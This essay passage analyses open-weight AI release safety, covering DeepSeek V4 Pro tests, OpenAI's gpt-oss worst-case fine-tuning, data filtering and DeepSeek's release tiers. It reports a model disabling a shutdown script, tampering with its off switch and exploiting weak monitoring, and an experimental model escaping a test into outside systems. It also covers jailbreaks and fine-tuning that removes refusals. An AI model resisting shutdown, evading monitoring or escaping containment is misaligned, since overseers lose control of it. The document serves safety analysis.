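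The result is less alarming in light of the rest of the assessment, in which V4 Pro showed only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods. If a model disables a script but can't move to another computer, its owner can easily stop it by turning off the machine. On this evidence, V4 Pro hadn't reached the points at which Greenblatt would oppose publishing a model. Its dangerous abilities were also below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas Concordia AI tested.

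It is still a poor sign that a model behaves this way before it can make much use of the behavior. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported similar findings from a Chinese safety group. DeepSeek's latest model had better safety controls than earlier ones, but it could still turn off a program designed to stop it and exploit weak monitoring. It also went along with deceptive instructions on long tasks.

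The assessment also covered misuse. When testers kept adapting their jailbreaks, V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and added safeguards restored 18 to 47 points. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, notes that the American research group FAR.AI had also found the model's built-in safeguards brittle. Misuse was the more immediate concern for anyone deciding whether to download V4 Pro or let others download it. Concordia AI found that the model could already help people exploit software flaws and might help with some laboratory work in biology.

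Concordia AI did all of this through an API, which supports the objection to Greenblatt that outsiders can do valuable safety research without the weights if a company gives them good access. But an API test only shows how V4 Pro behaves as DeepSeek trained it. To learn how it behaves after someone else retrains it, outsiders need either the weights or a company willing to let them fine-tune the model.

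### Would anyone stop in time?

Greenblatt expected large companies and governments to stop publishing weights once models became dangerous enough, while *We Have No Plan* expressed doubt that they would. By the end of 2026, some evidence supported each view.

The idea that laboratories would meet the danger first held up fairly well. In the summer of 2026, an experimental model at OpenAI, whose best models are closed, broke out of a test and got into Hugging Face's systems. In this case the warning did reach the public, but Meta and several Chinese companies were still publishing new weights that August.

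DeepSeek announced a change on 3 December. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that its new policy requires one approval to offer a model online and another to publish its weights. Loss of control is one of four dangers that the company will assess. The conditions for publishing depend on how the model compares with its rivals:

| The model's dangerous ability in any one area | Condition for publishing the weights |
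|---|---|
| Below the best open model | Ordinary procedure |
| At least equal to the best open model but below leading closed ones | Measures to reduce the risk, tests without safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| Equal to leading closed models or better | As a rule, only if the company documents that the model is safely below a critical threshold |

*We Have No Plan* named DeepSeek among the developers likely to keep publishing whatever the risk. That prediction now seems too pessimistic, because DeepSeek says in this policy that it may withhold a model over loss-of-control risks. Still, the policy relies on experts' judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full analysis for the most capable models.

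The lowest tier also repeats a problem with marginal risk, since one reckless developer can lower the standard for DeepSeek too. If another company publishes a dangerous model, DeepSeek can publish a slightly weaker one under its ordinary procedure.

China's government, at least, has become more willing to act than *We Have No Plan* expected. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on AI that could cover open models. A Straits Times column, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argued that China wasn't cutting off the supply but was making clear that it could. This matters because many of the most popular open models are Chinese. But a government that can stop releases may do so for commercial reasons, or wait until the danger reaches its own citizens.

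A company or government that stops open releases at the right level of ability could still be too late, because people can bring out new abilities in an open model long after its release, as one reader of *We Have No Plan* pointed out. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI knew how to train a model like o1. By February 2025, somebody could have taught it to reason at length with the 1,000 examples from s1. If researchers discover how to make AI copy itself or do its own research, people could apply those methods to models that passed every test when they came out. The reader therefore wanted to judge releases by the computing used to train them rather than by what the models can do at release. Greenblatt's conditions and DeepSeek's tiers both rely mainly on what a model can do, so they would need a large safety margin to allow for later discoveries.

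## OpenAI's gpt-oss and testing before weights are released

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman was asked during a public Q&A on Reddit whether OpenAI would publish any weights. He said he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and it wasn't the company's highest priority. Six months later, after testing how dangerous others could make it, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

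### Why OpenAI published weights again

R1 had weakened one reason for keeping models closed. Withholding weights keeps an ability scarce only while nobody else publishes a similar model, and by 2025 several Chinese companies were publishing such models. Anyone who wanted to run a good reasoning model on their own machines was likely to choose a Chinese one. When gpt-oss came out on 5 August, Altman said he wanted the world to build on open AI made in the United States and based on democratic values. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had set a similar goal two weeks earlier.

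OpenAI probably lost little business by releasing gpt-oss. The larger of the two versions, gpt-oss-120b, did about as well on general tests as o4-mini, which OpenAI had started selling in April, less than four months earlier. Two days after publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was stronger than both, so it had given away a model about as capable as one it was about to replace. The open weights also let OpenAI reach customers who couldn't send their data to an outside company.

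Altman had postponed the release in July to allow more safety tests, pointing out that OpenAI couldn't take the weights back once they were out.

### Testing the model an attacker would make

Developers of open models had usually reported how often a new model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI thought this missed the main danger, because an attacker can retrain the model. They asked how capable gpt-oss could become if a skilled attacker retrained it to be as dangerous as possible. They assumed the attacker had good engineers and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but lacked the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

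The team then modified the model as an attacker might, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. This did not reduce its general ability. From that model, they trained one version to do well at biology using a web browser, and another to do well at hacking. They described their methods only in outline and did not publish the altered models.

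Human experts score about 20% on a biology test that requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI released scored zero because it refused to answer, but the altered version beat the experts. A developer that tested only the released model would have recorded a perfect safety result and missed that somebody could retrain the model to outperform experts.

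Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model from April, and with three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model's biological ability is "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, so o3 served as a benchmark for a level of ability the company considered acceptable.

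| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long answers on creating a threat | Worse | Too close to separate from all three |
| Fixing failed experiments, using unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
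| Four tests run with SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser |

The altered model still fell short of strong human experts at finding errors in procedures, although the team had trained it specifically for that.

The comparison with open models probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues compared the most dangerous version of gpt-oss with ordinary versions of the other models, which an attacker could also have improved by retraining. But this can't explain the whole difference, since even the unaltered gpt-oss beat the others on the test with unpublished procedures. The team concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

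The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks, because anyone misusing o3 had to get past OpenAI's safeguards. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. If the safeguards worked even moderately well, a real attacker would have got less help from o3 than from an open model of equal ability. The result also depends on OpenAI having been right that o3 was below the High level, and Ryan Greenblatt had not been sure of that.

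OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release. It brought in SecureBio for some of the tests and took comments from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but it made the release decision itself.

### Why the hacking version barely improved

To train and test the model's hacking, the team used contest problems in which a competitor exploits a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. The team trained the model on 264 of them and kept the professional-level problems for the final test. The model's score on those problems rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and remained below o3's. On five simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, every model including o3 failed completely without hints from the testers.

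The biology version had improved mostly because it stopped refusing and could search the web. Neither change helped much with hacking, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks and the retrained model didn't try to search in 74% of its attempts. It failed mostly because it misjudged how long things would take, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising ideas too early, problems that had little to do with security.

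An attacker could let the model keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional problems. Someone looking for flaws in a private copy of a program could make that many attempts, but on a live network so many failures would probably attract attention.

These results show what OpenAI could get gpt-oss to do in the summer of 2025. The team ran the model with fairly simple software and warned that more elaborate software might get better results. The frameworks used in the attacks of autumn 2026 confirmed this.

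### How the baseline rises

Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to marginal risk, meaning the risk gpt-oss added beyond that of existing models, because OpenAI would have no good way to intervene after the release. They also recognized that, under this approach, a series of open models could gradually reach a dangerous level even if no single release looked like a big step.

Imprecise tests make this worse. Some of OpenAI's scores had margins of error several points wide. Suppose five developers publish models one after another, each scoring four points higher on a biology test than the last. Each developer could report that its model was not statistically better than the one before, even though the total rise of 20 points would be obvious. From August 2025, the next developer could also compare its model with gpt-oss.

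A fixed limit solves the problem in principle. OpenAI's High level was one, and Wallace and colleagues urged developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. But somebody must decide what score counts as meaningful help for a novice. OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT Agent as High from July 2025 as a precaution, and two months earlier Anthropic had been unable to say for certain whether Claude Opus 4 had reached a similar level. A company that is unsure where the limit lies can easily end up comparing its model with everybody else's instead.

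### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If people can always retrain a model to stop refusing, a developer might do better to keep it from learning the dangerous material. OpenAI tried a mild form of this with gpt-oss by filtering out some hazardous text and using only about half as much of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. After they removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data seemed to have had little effect.

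O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried a much stricter version the same month. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, included Stella Biderman, who had defended openness after the LLaMA leak. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of text, and changed only how they filtered the text.

The filter had two stages:

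1. A program looked for terms from a list that another AI model had compiled from papers on hazardous biology. About 92% of the documents in the main part of training contained too few of these terms to matter and went straight through.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and judged whether each one was really about the hazardous subjects or just shared some vocabulary with them.

The strictest filter omitted the second stage, the classifier, and removed every document that the word list had caught. For another model, the classifier kept harmless documents in the data for the last part of training, which cut the share removed from that data from 9.4% to 5.0%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training, so a developer couldn't easily object to the extra computation.

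O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons. The questions are harmless, so the test measures dangerous knowledge only indirectly. Guessing gives 25%, and the team had trained the unfiltered model until it scored about 50% on the public version. The filtered models did much worse on this material but no worse on unrelated subjects.

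The more important result was that the filtered models substantially resisted the team's own attempts to train them on the missing biology, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier protections for open weights usually failed within a few hundred steps, and often sooner. This fits the view of Gudibande and colleagues that fine-tuning mostly draws on what a model already knows, since the filtered models knew little of this biology.

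Still, 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training text. The attacker OpenAI imagined, with a budget of more than $1 million, could afford far more training on a model of this size. The experiment shows that filtering stops cheap tampering of the sort that undid Llama 2's safeguards for $200, but not that it would stop a rich organisation.

An easier way around the filter is to supply the missing knowledge along with the question. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use hazardous information when it was included in their input, for example by a search tool. The researchers also tried circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material. This helped, but no combination of defences they tested withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied documents.

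That limit matters more for a model like gpt-oss than for the small ones in the experiment, because web search was one of the two main reasons OpenAI's altered version got better at biology. Filtering would probably still slow down a novice, who might not know which documents to look for or notice errors in the model's interpretation of them, but it would hinder an expert much less.

Filtering also has drawbacks and limits. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little, so some of the lost documents would have been useful to ordinary biologists. A developer could hardly filter out hacking in the same way, because most of the skill comes from ordinary programming, which many customers want. Removing facts about viruses also does nothing about misalignment, since a model trained without them can still disobey its users.

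With misalignment in mind, OpenAI also left gpt-oss's written reasoning visible and did not train it to look acceptable, so that researchers could watch for deception. It advised developers not to show the raw reasoning to their own users, because the reasoning might contain harmful material.

In November 2025, an update to the International AI Safety Report concluded that protections for open-weight models were still immature. Nearly a year later, Fasano and colleagues easily got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, which supports that conclusion. As long as it holds, a developer's decision to release the weights matters more than any protection built into them.

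### What DeepSeek promised in December 2026

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 sets out how the company will decide whether to release a model's weights. The policy has three tiers and requires separate approval for releasing weights. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek will compare a model with the best open and closed models separately for each kind of danger. A model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at biology would therefore face the stricter rules.

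The four dangers are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control, which includes models copying themselves or seeking power. This list is broader than the worst-case study of gpt-oss, which concentrated on misuse. OpenAI had tested separately whether gpt-oss could help with AI research, but did not try to improve that ability through training because it thought the model was too far from a dangerous level. DeepSeek's policy came a week after Concordia AI published its test of V4 Pro, in which the model tampered with its own off switch.

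In *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, the Beijing News reporter 赵 (2026) explains that testers must determine what each model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards can make the risk acceptable. Testing a model's inclinations is useful when DeepSeek runs the model itself. If the weights are published, the results may not stay true for long, because the next owner can change those inclinations by fine-tuning.

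DeepSeek also promises to test, without the safeguards that run on its servers, every model it plans to publish. R1 had been much less safe without them. But turning them off leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Unless DeepSeek also retrains the model, its test will be less demanding than OpenAI's and could miss abilities that an attacker would bring out.

| What DeepSeek commits to | What it leaves to its own judgement |
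|---|---|
| Testing models in all four areas before publishing weights | Which results are too dangerous, since the policy sets no fixed numerical limits |
| Approval by its ethics committee if a model at least equals the best open one in any area | Whether to invite outside experts |
| Withholding weights that match leading closed models unless it has documented a sufficient safety margin | How large that margin must be |
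| A statement with each release about the risks it assessed and why it published | Whether to publish the full analysis for its most capable models |

The committee must have at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Some of the people who approve a release may therefore have helped build the model or want to sell services based on it. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy requires evaluation teams to be independent of release teams. This should help, although everyone involved still works for DeepSeek.

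The rising baseline could undo even a decision to withhold a model. If DeepSeek withheld a model that matched the best closed one at hacking, another company would probably publish a better one within a year. DeepSeek's model would then drop to the lowest tier, even though it would be no safer than before.

The policy does contain something closer to a fixed limit. DeepSeek defines red lines for each area, based on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It must analyse how close a model comes to them, but only in the upper two tiers, so the models that benefit from a rising baseline can avoid this analysis. DeepSeek also says it won't release a model if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). If DeepSeek were careful, it could use that rule to stop a dangerous model in any tier, but nothing outside the company would force it to.

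The policy may no longer be in force. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, one day after the company posted it. DeepSeek may only be correcting it, but the promises are voluntary, so the company can revise or drop them before its next release.
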